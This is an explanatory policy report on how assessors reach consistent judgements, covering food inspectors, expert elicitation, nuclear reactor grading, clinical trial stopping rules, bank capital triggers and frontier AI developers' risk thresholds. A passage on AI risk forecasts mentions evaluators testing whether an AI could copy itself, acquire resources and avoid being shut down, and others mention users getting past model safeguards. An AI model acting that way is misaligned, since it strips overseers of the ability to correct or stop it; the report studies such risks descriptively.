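Ho explains that the increase in citations came from inspectors who had previously been reluctant to cite violations. When the most lenient members of a group become stricter and the others change little, the group's decisions become more alike. The inspectors' decisions would also have become more alike if the strictest inspectors had started to ignore violations.

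Suppose two inspectors each check 1,000 items, of which 100 are violations (the numbers are invented). Both have the same skill, with a d′ of 2, but the strict one uses a cut-off of 1 and the lenient one a cut-off of 2. The strict inspector catches 84 violations and makes 143 unfounded citations, while the lenient one catches 50 violations and makes 20 unfounded citations. If the lenient inspector adopts the strict one's cut-off, their citation rates will match. The lenient inspector will then catch 34 more violations but make about 122 more unfounded citations, so the change is an improvement only if missing a violation is more than about 3.6 times as bad as making an unfounded citation.

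There is some reason to think that King County's inspectors had been too lenient. Ho, Sherman and Wyman report in *Do Checklists Make a Difference?* that these inspectors cited hand-washing violations in 3% of inspections, while inspectors from the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) observed them in 76% of visits. The FDA figure comes from the agency's own study of restaurants and other food businesses, so the kitchens may not have been comparable, but that could hardly explain a gap this large. Most of the extra citations by lenient inspectors were therefore probably correct.

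Ho and Sherman (2017), in *Managing Street-Level Arbitrariness*, say that the trial increased accuracy as well as consistency. But citations record only what inspectors wrote down, so measuring accuracy would require something like a more thorough inspection of the same kitchens on the same day.

Peer review may well have improved some inspectors' skill. One inspector, Ray Solis, routinely asked delicatessen managers to take apart their meat slicers. A year earlier, a slicer that was clean outside but dirty inside had contributed to a salmonella outbreak. Colleagues who learned to do this from Solis could find contamination they would otherwise have missed, without becoming stricter about anything else.

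Peer review can change assessors' skill, their cut-offs and how they read the rules, but it also makes them less independent. The pairs in King County recorded their findings before talking, so the department could still see where they disagreed. But inspectors who train together may pick up one another's mistakes as well as good habits, and a mistake they all share will no longer show up as a disagreement. An organisation can reduce this risk by having an outsider inspect a sample of the same cases.

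Other trials of peer review have had mixed results. Ho and Ouellette, in *Improving Scientific Judgments in Law and Government*, tested outside scientific review for patent examiners and found weaker results and higher costs than earlier writers had predicted. Boudreau, in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, reviews experiments on how scientists evaluate research. Changes to the review process often altered reviewers' behaviour and sometimes their scores and decisions, but there is weaker evidence that they improved judgement.

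### Checklists, training and corrected scores

King County had tried another way of guiding its inspectors in 2005, when it adopted a new health code. Inspectors had previously written down whatever violations they noticed. On the new form, they had to mark every serious item as "in" or "out" of compliance, but still recorded less serious items from memory. If inspectors had been overlooking serious violations, the checklist should have reminded them to look.

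Ho and colleagues used the change as a natural experiment. They followed 15 items whose meaning had stayed the same through 95,087 inspections by 37 inspectors between 2001 and 2009. They compared the change in serious items with the change in less serious ones, so that a general shift in restaurants' hygiene or inspectors' strictness would not be mistaken for an effect of the checklist.

| Type of item | Cited before the new form | Cited after the new form |
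| --- | --- | --- |
| Serious, moved to a checklist | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Less serious, still from memory | 4.4% | 4.2% |
| Staff training, reclassified as serious | 7.5% | 11.0% |

The checklist had no detectable effect on how often inspectors cited an item, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out a substantial increase. It didn't make inspectors more alike either. Citations rose clearly for only one item, a requirement that all staff have food safety training. The department had reclassified that item as serious and moved it near the top of the form. The item was also on the checklist, but the checklist had no detectable effect on the other serious items, so the new label and position are the more likely explanation.

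The requirement itself had not changed, so the label may have led inspectors to lower their cut-off for that item. It is unclear whether this made food safer. According to Ho and colleagues, the evidence that such training improves hygiene is mixed, so the change may have drawn attention away from more important violations. An organisation can evidently change what its assessors report by telling them what is serious, so it needs to be right about what it tells them.

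The study doesn't show that checklists are useless everywhere. Many of these inspectors had long experience and settled habits, and the department didn't train them to use the checklist. In a study of eight hospitals, the rate of surgical complications fell from 11% to 7% after they introduced a checklist. But those hospitals had volunteered and also received presentations and data on their own failures, so the checklist may not have been the cause.

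The evidence on training is thin. Ho and Sherman found almost no systematic studies of the training officials receive before they start making decisions. Reviews of courses for practising doctors found small improvements. The most effective courses were longer and interactive, used several teaching methods and served small groups from one discipline. A lecture on the code mainly affects how people read the rules, while practice on cases with known answers can improve skill. Either kind of training can make assessors less independent if it gives them all the same blind spot.

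King County also reduced the effect of differences between inspectors without changing the inspectors. When it introduced public restaurant ratings in 2017, it averaged each restaurant's last four routine inspections and compared the result with those of other restaurants in the same postal area. Most inspectors work in particular postal areas, so the comparison partly cancels out how strict each one is. This method needs many cases per assessor, so it is of little use for frontier AI models. After the ratings were introduced, however, inspectors cited fewer critical violations, although a separate team of contractors saw no appreciable change in the underlying risks. Ho and Elias took this as a sign that inspectors had become less strict. Inspectors may raise their cut-offs when a citation has more serious consequences for the restaurant.

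### Structured estimates: Delphi and IDEA

Food inspectors can check their judgement against a written code, but assessors of a new AI model often have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened. Structured expert elicitation methods collect such estimates from several people while limiting the influence of rank, confidence and whoever speaks first.

The oldest structured method is the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Experts answer a question privately. An organiser then shows them the group's answers and reasons without names, and they answer again, usually for several rounds. In *An Experimental Application of the Delphi Method to the Use of Experts* (1963), Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer asked seven experts how many atomic bombs an enemy would need to cut American munitions production by a given amount. The highest first answer was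 100 times the lowest (5,000 bombs against 50). The highest final answer was little more than twice the lowest, but nobody could check whether the final answers were closer to the truth.

Gene Rowe and George Wright (1999), in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, found 12 studies in which Delphi was more accurate than averaging people's first answers and two in which it was less accurate. Delphi was also usually more accurate than ordinary group discussion, though fewer studies compared the two. Many participants were students answering general-knowledge questions, so these results may not apply to specialists.

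The IDEA protocol is a more recent version, named after its four steps: investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Suppose four assessors want to know how likely users are to get past a model's safeguards within six months (the numbers are again invented).

1. Each assessor studies the evidence alone and gives the lowest plausible probability, the highest plausible one and a best guess, in that order. Thinking about both extremes first is meant to reduce overconfidence. The best guesses are 2%, 5%, 10% and 40%.
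2. A facilitator shows everyone the anonymous estimates, and the group discusses the reasons for them. It turns out that the assessor who said 40% had counted users who got a single harmless answer, while the others had counted only detailed help with a weapon. The group agrees on the narrower definition.
3. Each assessor privately makes a second estimate, without having to agree with anyone. The new best guesses are 3%, 6%, 8% and 12%.
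4. The facilitator averages the second estimates, which gives about 7%.

The first estimates averaged about 14%. If the group restricts a model when this probability is above 10%, clarifying a single definition has changed the decision. The assessors' thresholds for action haven't changed, because IDEA covers only questions of fact.

Victoria Hemming and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting Improved Quantitative Judgements Using the IDEA Protocol*, tested the method with 14 numerical questions about the future of the Great Barrier Reef. They divided 76 participants into eight groups and scored the estimates once the outcomes were known. The group averages almost always scored better than individual participants' estimates, and the second round improved both individual and group judgements, partly by removing ambiguity from the questions. Participants estimated quantities that researchers could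 later measure, not the probability of a rare event, so the study is weaker evidence about estimates of catastrophic risk.

Both methods make assessors less independent in the later rounds. If one assessor persuades three others with a mistaken argument, the final estimates will agree closely and all be wrong. A decision-maker should therefore keep both the first and final estimates, along with the reasons for any large change. An assessor may have a good reason to move from 40% to 12%, such as a definition, but moving only because everyone else was lower adds nothing to the group's evidence.

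### Cooke's method: weighting experts by their record

Roger Cooke's classical model leaves the experts' estimates unchanged and gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. The organiser knows the answers, or will soon, but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives three numbers that the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These divide the possible answers into four ranges, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

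The organiser counts how often the truth fell into each range and measures the mismatch:

I = Σ sᵢ × ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

Here, sᵢ is the share of true answers that fell into range i, and pᵢ is the share that should have. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would show a mismatch at least this large by chance. Comparing 2 × N × I with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom gives this probability, where N is the number of questions. The table gives this calculation for three invented experts who each answer 20 test questions.

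| True answers in each range | Outside the expert's 90% range | Calibration score | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 9, 9, 1 | 2 of 20 | 1.00 | 90.5% |
| 3, 7, 7, 3 | 6 of 20 | 0.10 | 9.5% |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 of 20 | 0.0001 | 0.01% |

The weights apply only if the three experts' ranges are equally narrow. Cooke's method multiplies each expert's calibration score by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges, because an expert can be well calibrated while giving ranges too wide to be useful. An expert whose calibration score falls below a minimum gets no weight.

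In *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, Abigail Colson and Roger Cooke (2017) tested the method on 33 past studies. They set the weights using 80% of the test questions in each study and scored the combined estimates on the rest. Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies on a measure that combined calibration with narrowness. Equal weights did better on calibration alone, so the advantage came from much narrower ranges. Narrower ranges do help a decision-maker, but the benefit is smaller than 26 out of 33 might suggest. Cooke was also testing his own method.

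Cooke's method can keep the experts fully independent, since they never need to see each other's answers. It can also make the group's result depend mostly on one person. In the table, the best-calibrated expert has over 90% of the weight. For AI, the harder problem is finding suitable test questions. An organiser could ask how a model scored on an unpublished evaluation, or how long testers took to get past its safeguards. But experts who predict those results well may be no better than others at predicting whether someone will use the model to kill people.

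### Expert estimates of AI risk

Expert elicitation can help turn a test result into a probability of harm. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled forecasters for the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic, accidental or deliberate, that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if AI models could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and fell back to 0.4% if a set of safeguards was also in place. Decision-makers can use such estimates to judge how much a capability finding should change the estimated risk and how much of the increase a restriction might prevent.

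Most of the experts didn't expect models to reach that level until after 2030, but a model had apparently reached it by the time the study came out. Using the median of the experts' answers doesn't help when most of them are wrong in the same direction.

An earlier project by the same institute shows that discussion may do little to narrow disagreement when people start far apart. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Josh Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. They estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, then spent weeks examining each other's arguments.

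| Group | Median before discussion | Median after discussion | Break-even cost ratio after discussion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worried | 25% | 20% | 4 |
| Sceptical | 0.1% | 0.12% | 832 |

The worried group's median estimate was 250 times the sceptics' before the discussion and about 167 times afterwards. If both groups had adopted the same threshold for action, their typical members would still have made opposite decisions at any threshold between 0.12% and 20%. The question covered all AI until 2100, so people may disagree less about the release of one model over the next year.

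Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might bring the two sides closer. The most useful one was whether evaluators would find that an AI model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Participants' answers implied that settling this would close only about 5% of the gap. The sceptics could accept such a finding and still think catastrophe very unlikely, often because they expected change to be slower and society to respond in time. Assessors who differ this much are unlikely to reach the same estimate before a release decision is due, though they might still agree on how to respond to a particular test result.

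## Do written triggers with fixed consequences bring assessors together?

Written triggers make the response to a given finding more uniform, but assessors can still disagree about the finding. A trigger is a condition, set in advance, that requires a specific action. For example, people who disagree about the probability of a disaster may still agree beforehand that two failed safety tests will lead to an extra inspection, but they may later argue about whether the second test was a failure.

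US regulators use triggers for nuclear reactors and banks, and medical researchers use them to decide when to stop a clinical trial.

### Coloured grades for nuclear reactors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) introduced its Reactor Oversight Process in 2000 to replace a system that critics considered inconsistent and subjective. The process is still the NRC's main way of overseeing safety at the country's 94 reactors, according to *Nuclear Power* (2025) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

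An inspector who notices a problem first asks whether the plant's owner broke a rule or standard and could reasonably have prevented it. If so, the inspector and regional staff decide whether the problem is "more than minor". If it is, it becomes a finding and gets a colour. For most reactor equipment, the colour depends on how much the problem raised the yearly probability of damage to the reactor's core. The NRC's inspection manual sets these bands:

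| Colour | Added probability of core damage per year | Safety significance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Green | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Very low |
| White | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Low to moderate |
| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Substantial |
| Red | Above 1 in 10,000 | High |

Suppose a broken backup pump raises the yearly probability of core damage by 1 in 50,000 while it is broken (the numbers are invented). If the pump was broken for 30 days, the added probability is 30/365 × 1/50,000, or about 1.6 in a million, and the finding is white. If it was broken for 15 days, the added probability is about 0.8 in a million and the finding is green. Often nobody knows exactly when a pump failed, so an inspector and an owner who agree on everything else can still disagree about the colour.

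Panels of experts set the thresholds for problems that don't translate into a probability of core damage, such as poor emergency planning. The NRC also gives colours to 17 performance indicators, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns, using data the owners submit.

An "action matrix" then links the colours to a response. The NRC divides safety into seven areas, and the response depends partly on whether a reactor's problems fall in the same area.

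| Column | What puts a reactor there | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Everything green | Normal inspections |
| 2 | One white, or two in different areas | An extra inspection of the cause and the repair |
| 3 | Two whites in one area, any three whites, or one yellow | A broader inspection of how far the problem extends |
| 4 | One red, several yellows, or an area with two whites or one yellow for at least five quarters | A team inspection, including whether the reactor can keep running |
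| 5 | Overall performance that the NRC considers unacceptable | An order to change, suspend or revoke the licence |

Regional offices handle the first three columns, and headquarters joins for the last two. The matrix leaves little discretion over the response to a single white finding. But column 5, the only one that always restricts what the owner may do, has no numerical trigger. To use it, the NRC must judge that it no longer has reasonable assurance that the owner will protect the public.

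### Regional differences in grading

GAO's *Nuclear Power* (2013) compared the NRC's four regional offices from 2000 to 2012. In the table, "serious" means white or worse. The figures also include violations that the NRC graded on a separate severity scale, with the least severe counted as green.

| Region | Green findings per reactor | Green findings per 1,000 inspection hours | Serious findings per reactor |
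| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Southeast | 57.1 | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| Northeast | 96.8 | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| Midwest | 131.2 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| West | 153.6 | 8.1 | 2.2 |

The western office recorded 2.7 times as many green findings per reactor as the southeastern one, but its rate of serious findings was only slightly higher. GAO concluded that the regions differed less on serious findings than on green ones. The Midwest doesn't fit that conclusion well, since it had twice as many serious findings per reactor as the Southeast. GAO traced the excess to one category on the separate severity scale, in which the Midwest recorded more than three times as many violations as other regions.

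The reactors might have differed. NRC officials suggested that older reactors have more problems, but the southeastern reactors were on average five years older than the western ones. Ownership is a more promising explanation. Companies that ran several plants owned 94% of the southeastern reactors and 24% of the western ones, and they often apply lessons from one plant to the others. However, some officials told GAO that the western office pursued green findings more aggressively and that managers interpreted "more than minor" differently. Offices could also record the same problem as one finding or several.

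In its reply to Congress, the NRC (2013) accepted that the regions differed but maintained that its process was reliable. GAO later recorded that the NRC then ran a table-top exercise in which staff from headquarters and all four regions had to identify and grade problems using the official guidance. Differences between the plants could explain the counts, but not the results of this exercise. According to the NRC's *Improving Our Aim for Consistent Reactor Oversight* (2015), the exercise and related interviews confirmed that the regions applied some of the guidance differently. The study found no connection between these differences and inspectors' experience. It also found that the agency's annual self-assessments had concentrated on significant issues, which had let the inconsistencies over minor ones continue for longer.

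NRC officials thought serious findings were more consistent because they received more review. A panel considers every finding that might be white or worse, and headquarters must approve any enforcement action. The numerical bands may also help, since "1 in 1,000,000" leaves less room for interpretation than "more than minor". But similar problems can deserve different colours. In one case, the same kind of pump failed at two plants, but one finding was green and the other white because the failures affected the plants' safety differently.

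A single green finding leaves a reactor in column 1, but four findings in a year with the same type of underlying cause could lead the NRC to declare a wider problem at the plant. That meant more work for the owner and more oversight. Between 2001 and 2012, the NRC declared such a problem at 39% of plants in the Southeast and 86% in the West. An office's reading of "more than minor" could therefore affect what happened to a plant, even though every office used the same matrix.

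### Guidance, audits and a higher bar

The gap between regions peaked in 2013, according to the NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026). The agency issued guidance and trained its inspectors in 2015. Green findings then fell, and the regions became more alike. As in King County, greater consistency doesn't prove that the inspectors became more accurate.

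Some of the NRC's green findings are "self-revealed", meaning that equipment failed or plant operation suffered, so they depend less on an inspector's judgement. These fell by 25% to 50% over about 20 years. The findings that inspectors identified fell much more sharply between 2015 and 2020, then rose more steeply until 2024. Plants probably didn't become safer and then less safe that quickly. The pandemic disrupted inspections in 2020, which explains part of the swing, but inspectors' cut-offs had probably moved too.

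The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the NRC's Nuclear Power Reactor Inspection Issue Screening* (2021) concluded that staff followed the guidance when they screened problems. But inspectors can follow vague guidance and still disagree. The auditors also checked the records of 142 violations on the separate severity scale and found that staff had entered 50 of them incorrectly in the agency's database. Many of the errors were clerical, such as missing numbers, but 13 entries should not have been on that scale. With about a third of these records wrong, the agency can't reliably use them to compare its regions.

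By 2026, NRC staff still considered the "more than minor" questions subjective and noted that the effect of the 2015 training was fading as inspectors left. They proposed replacing the questions with a test of actual impact. For example, an error that caused an unplanned shutdown would count as a finding, while one that might make the plant less reliable in future would be minor. Owners would still have to correct minor problems, but the NRC would publish fewer findings. The staff also proposed cutting routine inspection at a typical site by 38%, from 2,018 to 1,245 hours a year.

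As evidence that plants had become safer, the staff reported that events that could have led to an accident had fallen by about 60% in 25 years and that emergency shutdowns had roughly halved. They gave less weight to the number of green findings because it depended too much on how inspectors had read the guidance. The change was also a response to Congress, which had told the NRC to become more efficient, and to an executive order requiring it to reduce unnecessary burdens. The official who signed for the Midwest region did not concur with the proposal.

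The Commission approved most of it in March 2026 (NRC, *Staff Requirements*). It asked for refresher training and later reviews, and allowed the NRC to increase inspections again if safety declined significantly. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the changes would let the agency and industry focus on what matters most.

The new test will probably make grading more consistent, since inspectors can agree more easily on whether a reactor shut down than on whether it might have. But the grades will also take longer to reflect problems. At Davis-Besse in Ohio, leaking acid ate through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid before workers found the cavity in 2002. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) concluded that the NRC had received inaccurate and incomplete information about the plant from its own inspections and assessments. Because nobody had graded the problem, the matrix couldn't trigger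 a response to it.

The Pilgrim nuclear plant in Massachusetts shows how a modest early trigger can help. It reached column 4 in 2015 on three white findings, with no yellow or red ones, and the closer inspections that followed found major problems, according to an NRC speaker quoted in Nuclear Plant Journal (2019). This supports acting on white findings, but it is weaker evidence for keeping the lowest green ones, which the 2026 change removes. Still, NRC staff listed slower detection of early warning signs as a disadvantage of inspecting less.

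### Stopping a clinical trial

In many large drug trials, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting the drug. A data monitoring committee of independent doctors and statisticians sees the results as they accumulate and advises the trial's sponsor whether to continue. Before the trial starts, the sponsor usually sets a stopping boundary, the strength of evidence at which the committee would normally recommend stopping. The boundary has to be stricter than the usual 5% significance level because the committee looks at the results several times.

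Each additional look at a trial's results raises the chance of a false positive. At the 5% level, a useless drug has a 5% chance of appearing to make a difference at any one look. Five looks at separate sets of patients would produce at least one false positive 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵). In a real trial, later looks include the earlier patients, so the results are correlated and the figure is lower. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe (1969) calculated it as 14% in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data*, nearly three times the intended rate.

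John Haybittle (1971) and Richard Peto and colleagues (1976) proposed a simple remedy, which is to require very strong evidence at every look before the last. The final test can then stay close to the usual 5%. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming (1979), in *A Multiple Testing Procedure for Clinical Trials*, proposed a boundary that starts extremely high and falls as the data accumulate. At look k out of K, the committee stops if

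|z| > c × √(K / k)

where z is the difference between the two groups, measured in standard errors. The constant c keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%. For five looks it is 2.04. The table compares the two boundaries, with p standing for the probability of a difference at least that large if the drug did nothing.

| Look | Haybittle-Peto: stop if p is below | O'Brien-Fleming: stop if z is above | O'Brien-Fleming: equivalent p |
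| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.001 | 4.56 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 3.23 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 2.63 | 0.0084 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 2.28 | 0.023 |
| 5 | About 0.05 | 2.04 | 0.041 |

A result of p = 0.005 at the third look would cross the O'Brien-Fleming boundary but not the Haybittle-Peto one. Two committees with the same data but different boundaries could therefore give different advice, which is one reason to choose the boundary before anyone sees results. Any assessor who tests something repeatedly and reacts to the first alarming result has the same reason to set a threshold in advance.

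Committees treat the boundary as a guideline, mainly because it usually covers one outcome while a drug can have many effects. Two trials of hormone treatment after the menopause ended early in the Women's Health Initiative, a US programme. The programme used O'Brien-Fleming boundaries that required less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit, in effect treating a missed harm as worse than a missed benefit. In 2002, the trial of oestrogen with progestin stopped after breast cancer crossed its boundary and a combined index of outcomes also pointed to overall harm. In the trial of oestrogen alone, no outcome had crossed a boundary, and the committee was divided about whether to stop. The National Institutes of Health, which funded the programme, ended that treatment in 2004 because it raised the risk of stroke and did not appear to prevent heart disease.

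Committees can also let a trial continue despite impressive results. In the CHARM trials of candesartan, a heart failure drug, early results showed a large enough reduction in deaths for the committee to consider stopping. It chose to continue, and the final reduction was only 9% (p = 0.055). If the trials had stopped early, their results would have greatly overstated the benefit.

This seems to be a general problem. *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler et al., 2010) compared 91 trials that had stopped early with 424 similar trials that had not. On average, the relative risk in the stopped trials was 0.71 times that in the others. If complete trials found that a treatment cut a risk by 20%, the stopped ones would suggest a cut of about 43%. Some statisticians objected that this comparison exaggerates the bias, because trials that ran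 to the end are more likely to have had weaker early results. Even so, trials that stop when their results look unusually good will tend to overstate the benefit, because lucky results make stopping more likely.

Deaths are easy to count and z is easy to calculate, so a committee seldom has reason to argue about whether a result has crossed the boundary, and argues instead about what to do next. Leaving that decision to the committee works reasonably well because its members are independent of the sponsor and see all the data, but two committees could still act differently on the same result.

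### Prompt corrective action for banks

Congress gave bank regulators much less freedom. During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, regulators let many insolvent lenders stay open in the hope that they would recover. The crisis cost taxpayers about $124 billion. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) had explained this kind of failure. One of its examples is a government that says it won't build flood defences for houses on a flood plain. People build there anyway because they expect the government to relent once the houses exist, and it does. Similarly, a regulator may sincerely intend to close failing banks but find a reason to give each one more time.

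A 1991 law therefore introduced prompt corrective action. It relies mainly on a bank's capital, which is the amount by which its assets exceed its debts. Capital absorbs losses before they reach depositors or their insurer. The leverage ratio compares capital with total assets, while the risk-based ratio gives more weight to riskier assets. The table omits some other ratios.

| Category | Risk-based capital | Leverage ratio | Main consequences |
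| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Well capitalised | At least 10% | At least 5% | None |
| Adequately capitalised | At least 8% | At least 4% | Needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4% | Must submit a recovery plan, limit growth and stop paying dividends |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | The regulator must go further, for example by forcing a merger or replacing managers |
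| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of assets or less | – | Normally closed within 90 days |

Regulators kept some discretion. They can treat a bank as weaker than its capital ratios indicate if it is run unsafely, and they can delay closing a bank if they document why another course would be better. Banks calculate and report their own capital, although examiners check their accounts.

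The rules had some effect before they forced anyone to act. *The Impact of FDICIA and Prompt Corrective Action on Bank Capital and Risk* (Aggarwal and Jacques, 2001) found that banks raised their capital ratios after the law passed. But the rules did not prevent losses to the deposit insurance fund in the 2008 crisis. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) found that every bank that went through prompt corrective action for lack of capital and then failed had caused the fund a loss. As a share of assets, these losses were similar to those from failed banks that had never triggered the process.

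The triggers came too late because capital is a lagging measure. Suppose a bank has $100 million in loans, funded by $94 million of deposits and $6 million of capital. Borrowers will never repay $10 million of the loans, but the bank has so far written off only $1 million. It therefore reports $5 million of capital on $99 million of assets, a leverage ratio of 5.05%, and still counts as well capitalised. But its loans are worth only $90 million, $4 million less than it owes depositors.

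GAO recommended that regulators consider adding other triggers, such as measures of how risky a bank's loans are. Examiners had often noticed problems well before a bank's capital fell, but GAO found that they were inconsistent about taking formal action. Regulators had discretion to act earlier and often didn't use it, so the crisis can't be blamed only on a rigid rule that prevented good judgement.

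Some supervisors also inflated the grades. In May 2008, a senior official at the Office of Thrift Supervision allowed IndyMac, a large Californian lender, to record $18 million from its parent company as if it had arrived by the end of March. The Treasury's inspector general found that this kept the bank in the "well capitalised" category, so it did not need permission to take deposits through brokers. IndyMac failed that July, at an estimated cost to the deposit insurance fund of $10.7 billion. An accurate grade would have brought restrictions two months earlier, though it probably would not have saved the bank.

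Silicon Valley Bank was classed as well capitalised until it collapsed in 2023. At the end of 2022, it had about $16 billion of equity and about $15 billion of losses on bonds that it planned to hold until they matured. Accounting rules let it leave those losses out of its capital, so the triggers, which Congress had introduced more than 30 years earlier, did not take them into account. The Federal Reserve's own review, published in April 2023, also criticised its supervisors for being too slow to act on weaknesses they had identified.

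### When does a fixed rule beat discretion?

When a grade automatically triggers a response, nuclear owners and banks have good reason to dispute the grade. A nuclear owner that can't negotiate over the extra inspection can still argue that the pump failed 15 days ago instead of 30. Harsher consequences strengthen this incentive, and they also tempt officials who dislike them to choose a milder grade. The NRC found no yellow or red problems between 2017 and 2020. Falling accident risk probably explains much of that, but staff may also have become more reluctant to use those grades.

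Arguing about the grade is still better in some ways than arguing about the response. How long a pump was broken is a factual question that engineers can investigate and an auditor can check later. It is harder to check whether an official was right to give a struggling bank another three months. A written response also applies to everyone with the same grade, so officials can't quietly exempt a well-connected company without falsifying something.

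Whether a rule leads to better decisions overall depends on how well its measure separates dangerous cases from safe ones and how much pressure assessors would face without it. Suppose 10% of cases are dangerous, a false alarm does 1 unit of harm, and a miss does 9. Suppose also that an expert who considers all the evidence has a d′ of 2, while a trigger based on one measurement has a d′ of 1.5. The table shows the total harm per 1,000 cases.

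| Who or what decides | d′ | Cut-off | Harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert with the best cut-off | 2 | 1 | 286 |
| Trigger with a fairly good measure | 1.5 | 0.75 | 408 |
| Expert under pressure not to restrict | 2 | 2 | 470 |
| Trigger with a poor measure | 1 | 0.5 | 555 |

The better trigger uses less information than the expert under pressure but does less harm, provided the pressure is strong. The two do equal harm when the expert's cut-off reaches about 1.8, which means the expert acts as if a miss were only 1.9 times as bad as a false alarm. If the trigger's measure is poor, the expert does less harm even under pressure. On these assumptions, a rule is most useful where officials face heavy pressure, as bank regulators did, and have a reliable, timely measure, which those regulators lacked.

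Louis Kaplow argued in *Rules versus Standards* (1992) that a precise rule takes more work to write than a vague standard but less to apply, so it is most worthwhile when many similar cases will arise. The NRC grades dozens of reactors every quarter and can revise its guidance when inspectors disagree. Developers release far fewer frontier AI models, and each may raise new problems, so there will be fewer chances to correct a bad trigger.

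## How do the thresholds for frontier AI differ from one another?

The main developers of frontier AI look for similar dangers, but their thresholds differ in the kind of attacker, amount of harm and level of proof they refer to. None of the four developers compared below publishes a probability of harm above which it would withhold a model. A developer may still sell a model that reaches a threshold. In September 2026, OpenAI released a model it had given its highest rating for hacking ability, and later that month it shelved the model's successor.

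### The wording at four developers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, for each danger it tracks. Anthropic's equivalent is its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, whose third version took effect in February 2026. Google DeepMind published the third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025, and Meta published its first *Frontier AI Framework* in February 2025. The table paraphrases the thresholds and gives the date of each document, because companies revise these documents often.

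| Developer | Biological and chemical weapons | Hacking | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High: meaningfully helps a novice make a known weapon. Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help | High: removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems by itself, or carries out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development as well, and a halt until OpenAI has specified them |
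| Anthropic, February 2026 | CB-1: significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use weapons that could be catastrophic. CB-2: significantly helps expert teams make weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | No formal threshold | Safeguards against misuse and theft, and published risk reports |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale | Helps with major attacks enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale | Review of the argument that the model is safe before general release |
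| Meta, February 2025 | High: significant help towards a catastrophe. Critical: makes one possible that otherwise would not be | The same two levels, for example for automated break-ins to well-protected company networks | High: no release until the risk is lower. Critical: stop development |

Google DeepMind's wording is the closest to a limit on risk because it refers to expected harm, which depends on how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. But it gives no number, so two assessors could agree about everything a model can do and still disagree about whether it adds "severe" expected harm.

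OpenAI's thresholds are more concrete but still open to dispute. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, calls the High threshold for hacking vague and objects to its emphasis on automation, since AI might make human hackers far more productive long before it replaced them. The critique also argues that misuse is a relatively small worry when a company runs the model on its own computers, because small-scale misuse would probably be noticed first and the company could then withdraw the model. That argument is stronger for hacking, where attackers make many attempts, than for pandemics, which a single successful attempt could start.

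### What counts as evidence

OpenAI tests a version of each model that almost never refuses a request and gives it the best supporting software available. It treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because users may later find ways to draw out more of its abilities. OpenAI starts with automated tests and decides in advance what score on each would suggest that the model may have reached a capability threshold. Experts can then investigate further, for example with laboratory studies. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leaders, who decide.

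A high test score therefore doesn't determine whether a model has crossed a threshold in the way that a capital ratio determines a bank's category. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations, says that some tests can help rule out a dangerous ability but can't establish that a model has it.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that 10% of models have a dangerous ability, and that 99% of those models and 50% of the others get a high score on a test. A low score then reduces the probability that a model has the ability from 10% to about 0.2%, while a high score raises it only to about 18%. As models improve and nearly all get high scores, the test can clear fewer of them.

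A developer must decide how to treat a model when it can neither confirm nor rule out that the model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI has sometimes treated such a model as though it had. In July 2025, it gave a High biological rating to ChatGPT agent, a system that can carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, and described the rating as a precaution. A developer that acts only when a dangerous ability is more likely than not would have applied no extra safeguards at a probability of 18%, even if it agreed with OpenAI about every test result.

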